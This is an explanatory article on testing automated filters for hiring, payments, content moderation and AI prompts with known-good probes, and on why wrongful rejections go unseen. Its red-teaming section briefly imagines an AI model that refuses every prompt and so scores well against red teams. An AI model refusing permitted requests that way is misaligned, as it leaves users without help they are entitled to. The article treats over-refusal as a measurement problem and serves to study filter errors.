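# Sending known-good cases to your own automated filters to find wrongful rejections

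## What does it mean to send a known-good case to your own filter?

Organisations use automated filters to block posts, payments, job applications and prompts to AI models. They can test such a filter by sending it a case that clearly deserves acceptance and checking whether it gets through. If the filter rejects the case, it is probably rejecting similar real cases too. Operators seldom learn of these mistakes otherwise, because the people a filter rejects tend to leave, or never find out why they were rejected. Cryptography, retail, laboratory work and software testing have older, related methods, and most of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

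ERE's *Who's Really Rejecting Your Resume* (2024), a recruiting trade article, reproduces a Reddit post from that year in which an anonymous technical lead described a test of this kind. His company's human-resources department had spent three months failing to find a developer for his team. Whenever he asked about progress, he was told that some candidates had applied but failed the first screening. He then applied himself, using a new email address, a false name, and a modified version of his own CV. He was rejected immediately, before anyone could have read it. The job required Angular, a framework for building web applications, but the department was looking for AngularJS, an older and different framework, and its system rejected every CV that didn't mention AngularJS. By his account, the company fired half of the department in the following weeks.

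Nobody has confirmed the story. Later news reports, such as NDTV's and IBTimes UK's *'Lazy and Mediocre' HR Team Fired After Manager's Own CV Gets Auto-Rejected*, rely on the same post and exaggerate it by saying the entire team was fired. ERE also mentions a deleted comment, equally unconfirmed, from someone claiming to be the recruiter, who said the wrong setting was deliberate because the lead had "become impossible to deal with". The story is therefore no evidence of how often such errors happen, but it illustrates the reasoning behind the test.

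The lead knew the correct outcome before he applied, since he knew what the job needed. His CV went in by the ordinary route and met the same rules as everyone else's. When the outcome differed from the correct one, that single rejection was enough to establish a fault somewhere on the route, without statistics and without a complaint from any applicant. The speed of the answer pointed to the automated part. (ERE goes on to suggest that employers hold back automatic rejections for some hours, so that candidates will think a person made them. A delay like that would have hidden the clue from him too.)

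The rejection alone did not show the cause, so somebody had to look at the search terms. One rejection usually isn't enough to learn much about how many good applicants a system loses. In this story it was, because the rule mechanically rejected every CV that lacked a certain word.

### The basic terms

A *filter* is an automated system, or the automated part of a process, that accepts, rejects or diverts cases, for example by sending a payment to manual review. A "knock-out" question on a job application is a filter if software applies the rule and nobody reads the application. If a recruiter rejects every low-scoring applicant unread, the software's scoring is the automated part of the process. Recruiters often object that their applicant tracking system, the software in which an employer collects and sorts applications, rejects nobody. Jay Miller, who runs the recruiting firm Uplink and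 is quoted by ERE, lists what may have happened instead: a person read the CV and rejected it, the applicant failed a knock-out question, or a person rejected the application without looking. The objection is fair as a point about responsibility, since a person chose the rule, but the definition of a filter here depends only on what is automated.

A case is *known-good* if someone has established, before submitting it, that the filter should accept it, and *known-bad* if they have established that the filter should reject it. Either becomes a *probe* when someone submits it to test the filter. A *wrongful rejection* occurs when the filter rejects a case it should have accepted.

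Two different numbers describe how bad the problem is, and people often confuse them. Take an invented payment filter that handles 10,000 payments:

| | Filter accepts | Filter rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cases | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Bad cases | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,100 | 900 | 10,000 |

The *wrongful-rejection rate* is the share of all good cases that the filter rejects: 180 out of 9,000, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of rejected cases that deserved rejection: 720 out of 900, or 80%. The wrongful-rejection rate has the good cases as its denominator and precision has the rejected ones, so one can change while the other stays put. If *b* is the share of bad cases in the traffic, *t* the share of bad cases that the filter catches and *w* the wrongful-rejection rate, then

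precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*w*).

Suppose fraud becomes rarer, so that only 100 of the 10,000 payments are bad, and the filter doesn't change. It now rejects 198 good payments and 72 bad ones. The wrongful-rejection rate is still 2%, but precision has dropped to about 27%, so nearly three in four rejections are mistakes.

Every known-good probe is good by construction, so the share that the filter rejects is an estimate of the wrongful-rejection rate, *w*, at least for real cases that resemble the probes. The probes can't be used to estimate precision, because precision depends on how much bad traffic arrives, and a set of good cases contains no information about that.

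A wrongful rejection is commonly called a "false positive", but that term can confuse people from different fields because a "positive" is whatever a test is looking for. A fraud system looks for fraud, so its false positive is an honest payment that it blocked. Content moderators use the term the same way. Someone selecting job applicants is looking for suitable people, so a false positive in hiring is often an unsuitable person who got through, and a good applicant whom the system rejected is a false *negative*. If a vendor promises "few false positives", a payments team may expect few wrongful rejections while a recruiting team expects few wrongful acceptances, whereas "wrongful rejection" means the same to both teams.

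### Four forms of the test

A *known-answer test* is a fixed input with a stored correct output, run to check that a system still works. Cryptography has the strictest version. A cryptographic module is a device or program that encrypts, decrypts or authenticates data, and a faulty one is hard to spot by eye, since correct ciphertext looks like noise anyway. Under NIST's *FIPS PUB 140-1*, the 1994 standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a module has to test itself each time it powers up:

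1. It enters a self-test state, without waiting for an operator, and holds back all data output.
2. It runs each of its cryptographic functions on data for which the correct output is already on file.
3. It compares the new output with the stored one.
4. If every test passes, it signals success. If any output differs, it enters an error state, signals the error, and performs no cryptographic operation while that state lasts.

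The module must also let its user start the same tests on demand. The 1994 standard allowed manufacturers to leave out the known-answer test if they built in two independent implementations of the algorithm and compared them continually. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements*, the August 2024 guidance for a later version of the standard dropped references to the comparison and fault-detection alternatives because they were impractical in most cases. NIST was still revising the self-test rules in November 2026.

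An early example of known-answer testing dates from 1977, when the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, was certifying hardware for the new Data Encryption Standard. *Validating the Correctness of Hardware Implementations of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Gait, 1977) set out 291 test cases with known results, which took less than five minutes to run. So few were enough because much of the cipher is linear, and a linear operation that gives the right answer on a full set of basis vectors (inputs from which one can build every other input) gives the right answer on every input. The substitution tables are not linear, so for those the Bureau ran nearly 200 random trials until it had sets of 19 inputs that touched every entry at least once. It also added a randomised comparison against its own hardware, which could last eight hours.

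A filter for job applications or hate speech has no comparable structure. The stored answer for a known-good case is "accept", and a pass proves only that the filter accepts that one input. How far the result applies to other inputs depends on the filter's internal workings, which the operator may not know.

A *canary input* is a probe that the operator repeats on a schedule, so that a changed result gives early warning. The name comes from coal mining. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that after an explosion at Tylorstown Colliery in 1896, the physiologist John Scott Haldane concluded that carbon monoxide was to blame and proposed keeping birds or mice in mines, because gas affects them sooner than it affects people. The practice may predate Haldane, since Mental Floss' *The Dark History Behind the Phrase ‘Canary in the Coal Mine’* repeats a claim that Alpine miners in Austria had adopted canaries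 by the 1690s. A British law of 1911 required every mine with at least 100 underground workers to keep two or more small birds.

Software operators borrowed the word "canary". *Synthetic monitoring (canaries)*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes canaries as scripts that follow the same routes as a customer, as often as once a minute, even when there are no real customers. Those scripts mainly check whether a service responds and how quickly. A canary for a filter must also check the verdict, because a payment service that declines an honest customer within a tenth of a second still looks healthy on a chart of response times.

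*Mystery shopping* means testing a service by going through all of it as an ordinary customer or applicant. According to the literature reviewed in Douglas's *Mystery Shoppers*, the method goes back to the 1940s, and the trade magazine Quirk's traces it to checks on theft and employee honesty, mainly in financial services. Mystery shoppers record facts about the encounter, such as how many times the telephone rang or how long the queue was. They traditionally assess the procedure rather than the result, whereas someone testing a filter is mainly interested in the result.

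Bank supervisors also use mystery shopping, and a European Banking Authority report (EBA (2021)) collected 14 such exercises by national authorities. Many of these authorities stop before any contract, so the shopper learns what a bank tells its customers but not whether it would accept him. One authority ran an exercise closer to the subject of this report after a complaint that foreigners had difficulty opening basic payment accounts. The technical lead's application was also a rough form of mystery shopping, though he got no further than the first step of the service.

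A *seeded case* is a probe that somebody mixes into real work so that the people processing it cannot tell it apart. SAGE, an American air-defence system of the Cold War, used seeded cases to keep its radar operators alert. Gerald Weinberg applied the idea to software in *The Psychology of Computer Programming* (1971). He proposed planting errors in a program without telling the programmer where they are, then using the share he finds to judge how well he is finding the real ones. If he finds 15 of 20 planted errors and also 30 real ones, there were probably about 40 real ones, of which about 10 remain. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones, and the same condition applies to every seeded case. Laboratories, which mix blind samples into their ordinary work, have the longest record of using the technique.

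The forms overlap, and a single probe can take several at once. A shop with a payment filter might store the details of an honest purchase and run them through the filter's software after each update, expecting "accept", which is a known-answer test. It might make the same small purchase with its own card every hour, as a canary input. An employee might open an account, order something, wait for the parcel and send it back. This is mystery shopping, and it would also reveal a wrongful rejection at the refund desk. The shop might also place an invented but ordinary order among the suspicious ones that its staff review by hand, without telling them. This is a seeded case, and it tests the reviewers along with the software.

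### Neighbouring practices and one-off audits

Red-teaming looks for the opposite failure, wrongful acceptance. A red team attacks a system, or plays the part of an abuser, to find out what harmful things get through. An AI model that refused every prompt would do very well against a red team trying to extract harmful answers, while one that accepted every prompt would pass every known-good probe. Anyone who sends only one kind of case can therefore improve a filter's results on that kind while ruining its handling of the other, which is the reason for keeping some known-bad cases beside the known-good ones.

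The word "canary" has two other meanings in software, and neither involves a known-good case. In a canary release, a company gives a new version of a program to a small share of its users before the rest. Nobody has worked out the correct result for those users in advance. A canary string is a unique piece of text planted in a document or dataset. If the string turns up elsewhere, such as in an AI model's output, the owner knows that the data leaked or that somebody trained on it.

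The technical lead did a one-off audit, prompted by suspicion after three months without a candidate. Some of the bank supervisors' exercises also began with a complaint or a suspected breach, although the EBA says that in most cases mystery shopping is part of standard on-site supervision or of a targeted investigation. Testing only on suspicion is a poor way to find silent errors, because they arouse little suspicion. A result also goes out of date when someone edits a rule or the vendor installs a new model, because the filter that was tested is no longer the one in use.

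In 1977 the Bureau examined a single cryptographic device from a manufacturer's production line and certified the design, leaving the quality of later devices to the manufacturer. The 1994 standard required every module to contain the test and run it at every start. Regular probing of a filter is like the 1994 test. The probes stay on file, each with its correct outcome and the reason for it, and they run on a schedule and after every change, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. If the company in the Reddit story had sent a suitable CV through its system every Monday, it would have lost about a week of applicants instead of three months.

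Someone also has to decide beforehand what happens when the filter fails the test. A cryptographic module stops working when it fails such a test. Few banks or employers could switch off a filter each time it rejected one good case, so they need a milder response and a named person responsible for carrying it out.

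## Why do wrongful rejections go unnoticed, and what can reveal them?

A payment company that accepts a fraudulent payment usually finds out some weeks later, when the cardholder sees the charge on a statement and disputes it. If the company blocks an honest payment, there is no charge to dispute. Its records show a rejected payment with a high risk score, just as they do when the filter stops a real fraud.

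The same thing happens wherever a filter acts on its own decisions. After a case is accepted, later events show whether accepting it was right: the borrower repays or doesn't, the new employee does well or badly, readers report the post or leave it alone. Nothing comparable follows a rejection, so the filter's guess remains the only information about the case. Researchers call this *one-sided feedback*.

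The operator of the invented payment filter from the previous section would eventually learn that 8,820 of the accepted payments were good and 280 were bad. Of the rejected payments, the operator would know only that there were 900, not that 180 of them were good. Without that second number, the operator cannot compute the wrongful-rejection rate or the precision. The available figures also make a strict filter look better than it is. If the operator tightens the filter, fraud among the accepted payments falls, and the only sign that it turns away more honest customers is a dip in sales that could have many other causes.

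### Bail, apples and loans

Computer scientists and statisticians have studied one-sided feedback under several names. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. The recorded outcomes, or labels, therefore come from defendants whom judges chose to release, not from a random sample. The paper compares judges with a computer model using a method called *contraction*, which relies on differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, which provides outcomes missing from the strict judge's files. An automated filter usually applies one threshold to everyone, so there are no lenient decisions to learn from.

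This problem is commonly called *selective labels*. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of it in fields including medical testing, hiring, credit, policing and content moderation. Researchers are still working on it. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system on data collected under the old one.

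*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes rejected cases where the right answer exists but is hidden from those where it would exist only if the case had been accepted. This matters for any remedy because a person can still read a removed post and decide whether it breaks the rules, but nobody can look up whether a refused applicant repaid a loan that was never made.

Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. In *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) studied a learning program that gets feedback only when it accepts an item. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) describe a learner who must taste or discard apples as they arrive one at a time. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

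Two examples from Raman and colleagues, restated with apples, show how lopsided this is. Suppose there are infinitely many varieties and exactly one is rotten. A learner that tastes every apple until it finds the rotten variety makes only one mistake. Now suppose exactly one variety is good. If the learner were told after each choice whether the apple was good, it could discard every apple until it discarded a good one, and would again make only one mistake. But if discarding an apple reveals nothing about it, the expected number of mistakes keeps growing, roughly with the square root of the number of apples.

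Helmbold and colleagues also found a remedy. It takes a deterministic learning method designed for full feedback and randomly turns some of its rejections into acceptances, less and less often as time goes on. If the original method makes at most *M*₊ wrongful acceptances and *M*₋ wrongful rejections, then over *T* cases the converted method makes, on average, at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋)

mistakes. With *M*₊ and *M*₋ both equal to 10, the limit under full feedback is 20 mistakes. Under one-sided feedback it is about 642 in 10,000 cases, and nearly all of the increase comes from the term for wrongful rejections. The limit does shrink as a share of the traffic, from 6.4% at 10,000 cases to about 0.6% at a million.

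*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the first widely applicable method for learning without randomness, although any such method must still accept some doubtful cases. Deliberate exploration doesn't always help. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) reports that when D. Sculley tried the random conversion on e-mail spam, it did worse than a simple "greedy" filter that learned only from the mail it accepted. The theoretical guarantee covers the worst possible sequence of cases, and ordinary e-mail may be much easier than that.

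Lenders have the longest practical experience with this problem. They call estimating how rejected applicants would have behaved *reject inference*. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a bad risk. Others use a model trained on accepted borrowers to label the rejected applicants, or give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods against real outcomes, using data from a company making small loans in Spain that had approved 1,967 applications at random. Of the borrowers the company accepted normally, 39% turned out to be bad risks, compared with 66% of the random group.

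The researchers trained a credit model with each method and used the random group to estimate the share of bad loans among those the model would accept. The share was 23.9% when they ignored rejected applicants, 22.1% with their own method, which labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes it can predict with fair confidence, and 31.4% when they labelled all rejected applicants as bad. They concluded that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve a credit model.

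*Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more elaborate version, a payment filter that learns from blocked payments as well as approved ones. Its precision, weighted by the money at stake, was on average 3.36 percentage points higher than that of a comparable filter trained only on approved payments. The paper warns against treating the labels inferred for blocked payments as the truth, since they can carry over the old filter's biases.

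All these methods extrapolate from accepted cases to rejected ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for a skewed sample often fail here, even if the data include everything that influenced the decisions. One reason is that if a filter has rejected every applicant of some type, reweighting can't produce an accepted one to learn from.

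### How retraining can entrench an error

Many operators regularly retrain their filters on recent data, but wrongful rejections can survive any number of rounds because they don't show up in that data. Retraining does correct wrongful acceptances, since those show up.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove the point with a very small example. There are two types of applicant, which one can call A and B. A makes up 90% of the population and B the other 10%, and every single applicant is good. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It gives type B the score θ and type A the score −θ, and it accepts anyone who scores zero or more. With complete data, training would set θ to zero and the filter would accept everybody. But suppose θ starts slightly above zero:

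1. The filter rejects all of type A, nine applicants in ten.
2. The only outcomes that come back are for type B, and all of them are good.
3. Retraining on those outcomes makes the model more confident in type B, so it pushes θ up to the highest permitted value.
4. The filter goes on rejecting all of type A, now by a wider margin.

Every applicant the filter accepts turns out well, so it looks perfect in the operator's figures even though its wrongful-rejection rate is 90%. The model is unrealistically crude because it cannot score both types highly. A richer model could avoid this particular error, but the accepted data would contain no evidence of it.

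Jiang and colleagues show that the same result can arise more subtly, from sound data and an unlucky sample. In their theorem, one applicant in ten belongs to a subgroup that shares no features with the rest, and its members deserve acceptance by a narrow margin. The filter starts from a random sample with complete outcomes. If that sample includes 25 members of the subgroup, individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the true average is 0.1 above the cutoff, then the estimated average has a standard error of 0.2 and about a 31% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the filter rejects the whole subgroup from then on, receives no more outcomes for it, and "never ends up correcting itself". The total loss grows with every further round. If the estimate had been too high, the filter would have kept accepting members of the subgroup, and their outcomes would have corrected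 the estimate.

The damage is smaller under less extreme conditions. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 batches of applicants, using only the outcomes of those it had accepted. The model improved as data accumulated, but the share of bad loans among those it accepted was still about six percentage points higher than with a model trained on every applicant's outcomes. If the number of loans is fixed, each extra bad borrower takes the place of a good one, so this gap also represents wrongful rejections. The lender would have missed most of the problem in its own figures, because the model appeared to let through about 1.4% bad loans when tested on accepted customers, compared with about 21% on a representative sample.

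### What Reddit's moderators can see

Feedback is also one-sided for filters that follow hand-written rules instead of being trained. Many of the volunteers who moderate Reddit's discussion groups use AutoModerator, a program that removes posts according to rules the moderators write, such as lists of banned words. It removed about 103.6 million items in 2021, or 58.9% of everything that moderators removed, according to Reddit figures cited in *ModSandbox* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Song and colleagues surveyed 50 moderators and interviewed five who had configured the program.

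The moderators found it hard to detect wrongful removals once a rule was live. If a rule misses an offensive post, readers report it, and it appears in a queue that moderators check anyway. Moderators learn of a wrongly removed post only if its author writes to them or if they go through the log of removals. One of the five said of removed posts, "I won't, you know, necessarily see them by default", and added that he didn't search the log very often. Reddit has no official individual appeal process for AutoModerator's removals, and Song and colleagues think the inconvenience leads many authors to give up.

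Two of the five moderators interviewed had started testing their rules from fake accounts. These were rough probes because, as Song and colleagues point out, a few imaginary posts represent real ones poorly. They built ModSandbox, which runs a draft rule over posts already in the community without affecting them and ranks the most likely mistakes. In a comparison involving 20 moderators, those with the full tool wrote more consistent rules than those with a basic version. The five interviews show why even a diligent moderator with a complete log may miss wrongful removals, but not how common those removals are.

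### Four ways to find the errors

An operator can find wrongful rejections by waiting for complaints, having experts recheck a sample of rejections, letting some rejected cases through at random, or submitting cases known to be good.

| Method | What it measures | What it misses | Main cost | Time until a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that the rejected party notices and contests | People who leave, or never learn of the rejection | Handling complaints, plus the effort of those who complain | Hours to months, depending on them |
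| Expert re-review | Precision, in the experts' judgement | Outcomes that only acceptance would produce | Experts' time | Days |
| Randomised release | Precision, by actual outcome | Small groups, and cases too dangerous to release | Harm done by bad cases let through | As long as outcomes take, often weeks or months |
| Known-good probes | Wrongful-rejection rate among the probes | Good cases unlike any probe | Building the probes and keeping them up to date | Minutes, if they run that often |

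**Complaints and appeals** are easy to collect and sometimes expose an error that nobody would have thought to look for. But their number alone doesn't show how many wrongful rejections there were, because the operator seldom knows what share of people complain. Nine justified complaints could come from 180 wrongful rejections if one person in twenty complains, or from 18 if half of them do. Willingness to complain also varies between groups, and a regular customer with an account manager will probably complain more than a first-time visitor. Complaints can even fall while a filter gets worse, if the people it turns away have stopped coming back.

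In **expert re-review**, the operator draws a random sample of rejected cases and asks qualified people to decide them afresh, preferably without telling them that the filter rejected them. If they would have accepted 30 out of 200, the estimated precision of the filter's rejections is 85%. Meta has published figures from re-review of its own moderation decisions. The method suits content moderation because the removed post still exists and an expert can read it. In lending, experts can say only whether they would have approved the loan, and they may share the filter's biases, especially if it was trained on their earlier decisions. Re-review also misses cases that were never logged, for example because an online form rejected the applicant's surname.

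In **randomised release**, the operator lets a small random share of rejected cases through and sees how they turn out. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 cases in a month, the operator releases 2% of them at random, and 30 of those 200 prove to be good. Because the sample is random, about 15% of all the blocked cases, or about 1,500, were probably good. Chance could easily have produced 20 or 40 good cases in the sample instead of 30, so the true total is plausibly between about 1,000 and 2,000. If the filter also accepted 88,500 good cases that month, it wrongly rejected about 1,500 out of 90,000 good cases, or 1.7%.

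This is the only method on the list that shows the real outcomes of cases the filter actually rejects, instead of relying on the filter's guess. It also requires the operator to knowingly let 170 bad cases through. A payment company can treat the losses as an expense, but a platform that blocks death threats, or a laboratory whose AI model refuses requests for help with weapons, could hardly justify letting such cases through.

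### When the chance of release depends on the score

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk on practice at the payment company Stripe, recommends releasing rejected cases with a probability that falls as the risk score rises, rather than giving every case the same chance. A case that the filter rates as almost certainly bad will usually be bad, so releasing it does more harm and reveals less than releasing a case just over the threshold.

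The released cases are then no longer a fair sample of the rejected ones, and the operator has to weight them. Let *p* be the chance of release that a case had when the filter rejected it. Then

estimated number of wrongful rejections = the sum of 1/*p* over all released cases that proved good.

A case with a 4% chance of release counts as 25 cases, because on average 24 similar ones stayed blocked. *Design and Evaluation of Personalized Free Trials* (2020), which uses this kind of weighting to compare marketing policies, cites a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson for it. Suppose the 10,000 blocked cases fall into two bands:

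| Risk score | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Proved good | Weight | Estimated good cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the threshold | 4,000 | 4% | 160 | 52 | 25 | 1,300 |
| Far over the threshold | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The estimate is again 1,500, but the operator has let through 137 bad cases instead of 170. Without the weights, the operator would estimate from the 53 good cases out of 190 that 28% of the blocked cases were good, or about 2,800, nearly twice the weighted estimate.

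The method has three requirements. The operator must record *p* when the filter makes each decision, because it may be impossible to reconstruct after the filter has changed. Every rejected case must have some chance of release, since a category that a fixed rule always blocks contributes nothing to the sum. And the cases must be independent. Manapat's example is a fraudster who tries the same card ten times in a row. Those ten attempts amount to one event, so the operator should release the whole session or none of it.

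If these conditions hold, the estimate is right on average, and the same released cases can also be used to evaluate a filter that has never gone live. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) makes this argument for search engines, where the choice is between possible results instead of between blocking and releasing. A payment company could use its released cases to estimate the effect of raising its threshold.

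An estimate that is right on average can still vary a lot. In the table, a single case in the upper band accounts for 200 of the 1,500, and a second would have raised the total to 1,700. Manapat describes a chart of performance over a moving 90-day window that jumped whenever a very heavily weighted payment, perhaps one representing 10,000 others, entered or left the window. Raising the lowest chances of release makes the estimate more stable but lets more fraud through.

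The other drawback is delay, because cardholders take time to dispute charges. Manapat allows about 60 days for the outcomes to arrive, so a faulty rule introduced on 1 March might not show up clearly in the results until May.

### What known-good probes add

An operator gets the result of a probe as soon as the filter decides. If it sends a set of probes every hour, it can discover within an hour that a rule is rejecting them. Because the probes are known to be good, nobody has to wait for an outcome or argue about whether a rejection was a mistake. The operator also does not have to let any suspect case through, so it can use probes where releasing rejected cases at random would be reckless. Probes follow the ordinary route from the beginning, so they can also reveal losses that happen before a case reaches the list of rejections.

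Probes have their greatest advantage with small groups. Suppose 90 of a filter's 90,000 good cases come from customers with an unusual but valid form of address, and the filter rejects all 90. A 2% random release would typically include about two of them among 200 released cases, and about one month in six it would include none. Even if both proved good, the operator would have no sign of a pattern. If the operator sent ten probes with such addresses, the filter would reject all ten on the first day. Probes can also expose the traps that retraining creates. In Valdrighi and colleagues' example, a single probe of type A would have contradicted the operator's perfect record.

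This strength makes the overall failure rate of a set of probes nearly meaningless as an estimate for real traffic. Suppose the operator sends 50 ordinary probes and 50 with the unusual addresses, and the filter accepts all the ordinary ones and rejects all the others. Half of the probes have failed, yet the filter is wrongly rejecting only 0.1% of its good cases. To estimate the real rate from the probe results, the operator needs to know how common each kind of good case is, including among the cases the filter rejects, and one-sided feedback hides this information. Randomised release or expert re-review can provide a rough estimate of it.

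Probes also test only what somebody thought to include. The moderators with fake accounts could catch a rule only if it removed a kind of post they had imagined. Complaints, re-review and release can all reveal wrongful rejections that nobody anticipated, and the good cases they uncover are natural candidates for the next set of probes.

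## How is a good probe built?

### Where the probe enters

An operator can submit a probe to the model alone, to the model together with the thresholds and rules that turn its score into a decision, or to the whole service, including account checks and human review. The choice determines which faults the probe can catch:

| Fault | Model alone | Model with thresholds and rules | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
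| Someone retrained or replaced the model | Yes | Yes, if a decision changes | Yes, if a decision changes |
| Moved threshold | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong rule | No | Yes | Yes |
| Broken data feed | No | Only if the filter fetches the data itself | Yes |
| Second filter upstream | No | No | Yes |
| Mistakes by human reviewers | No | No | Yes |
| Real cases have changed and the probes haven't | No | No | No |

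Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, has had at least three of these faults. According to Microsoft's incident notice *EX1227432* (2026), an updated rule about web links sent legitimate emails to quarantine between 5 and 12 February 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists earlier incidents. In 2024 the phishing filter misread the creation dates of web domains, and in May 2025 a machine-learning model marked mail from Gmail as spam. A test of the model alone could have caught only the Gmail fault. Ordinary emails sent every hour from outside accounts could have caught all three, if one account was with Gmail and the messages contained the affected kinds of links.

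Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. A software company that the vendor had engaged paid for the study. The service's risk score perfectly separated harmful English messages about gambling from harmless ones, yet the service recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Anyone who checked only the scores would have missed this problem. Results also changed when the vendor kept the same model and changed only the software layer around it. Of 443 cases sent in identical form before and after the change, 18 harmful ones gained a flag and 2 lost one.

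Testing the model alone is still useful because the model returns a score. If a good payment's score rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over several months and the filter rejects at 0.8, the operator can spot the problem before the filter wrongly rejects the payment. Submitting the same case at more than one point also helps locate faults. If the model accepts the case but the whole service rejects it, the fault is in another part of the service.

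Probing the whole service takes more resources, since it may involve real charges and reviewers' time. The probes can also turn a case that should be accepted into one that should be rejected. Thieves often check stolen cards with repeated small purchases, so if a shop tests its filter by buying the same item with the same card every hour, rejecting the payment may be correct.

Wherever the test cases enter the system, the operator has to define what counts as a pass. Tuzhykov counted a message as flagged only if the service recommended acting on it, not if the service merely recorded it. Manual review is hard to classify when testing a payment filter. A customer whose payment waits two days for a reviewer may buy the item elsewhere, so the shop might count a long delay as a rejection.

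### How to establish the right answer

If the stored answer is wrong, a correct decision sets off an alarm. There are four main ways to establish the answer.

An operator can write a probe so that its content determines the correct outcome. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) does this for hate speech filters. It changes one word to turn the hateful "I hate immigrants" into the harmless "I love immigrants".

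Longer texts are harder to get right. Tuzhykov had AI models rewrite harmful messages to remove everything harmful while keeping most of the words. Another model, which did not see the intended labels, judged 38 of the 71 rewrites by Google's Gemini still harmful, compared with 4 of the 90 by Anthropic's Claude. He had to sharpen the instructions and generate those cases again.

A probe can be built **by expert agreement**. Several qualified people judge each case separately, and the operator keeps the cases on which they agree. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their 3,901 sentences. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on all but 22. The researchers removed those 22 and every other sentence made from the same templates, 173 in total.

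In *HateModerate*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) were stricter when they matched examples to Facebook's rules, dropping any example that even one annotator objected to. They also took many labels from older datasets, and about 3.6% of the supposedly harmless examples turned out to be hateful. Operators who borrow probes from a public collection should therefore check them.

AI models now do some of this work. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tests filters for the actions of AI programming agents. OpenAI's GPT-6 wrote the cases, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of labels. This check takes little effort and catches slips, but it would miss a misreading that both models share.

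A probe can be built from a case whose outcome is known, such as the application of a past customer who repaid a loan. Repayment seems the most solid evidence that the lender's filter should accept the application, but one good outcome can be luck. If the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of default, it should refuse an applicant with a 30% chance, even though that applicant has a 70% chance of repaying. A customer who repaid several loans is therefore a safer choice than one who repaid a single doubtful loan.

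One-sided feedback also limits what past customers' applications can reveal. These customers all passed an earlier filter, so their applications can show that the present filter has become stricter, but they can't reveal a type of good applicant that the lender has always refused. Cases from a randomised release don't have this gap. With either source, the operator must submit only what was known on the day of the application, because later information, such as the repayment itself, would make the test too easy.

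Sometimes the date something was made is enough to establish the correct answer. A school that wants to test an AI-text detector can send it essays that pupils wrote by hand in 2010. No AI model wrote them, however stilted they sound, so no expert has to check them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026), a study of Reddit's moderators, similarly left out everything after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to avoid its influence. For essays, the cut-off should be some years earlier, since other programs could already write passable prose by then. Today's pupils also write about different subjects in different ways, so a detector might accept the old essays and still reject new ones that pupils wrote themselves.

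### Disputed cases and changing policy

Some cases have no agreed answer. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that moderators (human or automated) had made opposite decisions. In 93% of the disputes where a bot acted first and a person last, the person had restored something the bot removed. That figure is high partly because a removal that a person confirms doesn't count as a dispute.

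Restored posts may not be reliable known-good probes, because a reversal shows only that somebody disagreed with the filter, not that the filter was wrong. In an example from the same study, AutoModerator removed a comment, one moderator restored it, and another removed it again.

Röttger and colleagues left out kinds of speech on which there was no broad consensus, such as hateful jokes. This keeps the answers reliable, but it means their test does not measure how a filter treats humour. Tuzhykov kept one contested kind, messages in which people disclose harm done to them, but reported it separately so that readers who would label it differently could recalculate the results. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* has a label "unknown" for cases where the filter lacks the information to decide. If a filter can send cases to a person, it should do so with these, and the operator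 can test whether it does.

The correct answer for a test case can also change when the policy does. Zheng and colleagues based their examples on 41 hate-speech rules Facebook had in November 2022. One rule banned comparing people to certain objects, and an example of a violation was "Women are objects". Meta, Facebook's owner, changed its policy on 7 January 2025, and CNN (2025) reported that users could now call women household objects or property. Open Terms Archive's *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, which compares the old and new texts, lists the ban on such comparisons among the deleted rules. The change thus turned known-bad cases for Facebook's filter into known-good ones. "Good" here means only that the operator's current policy allows the case.

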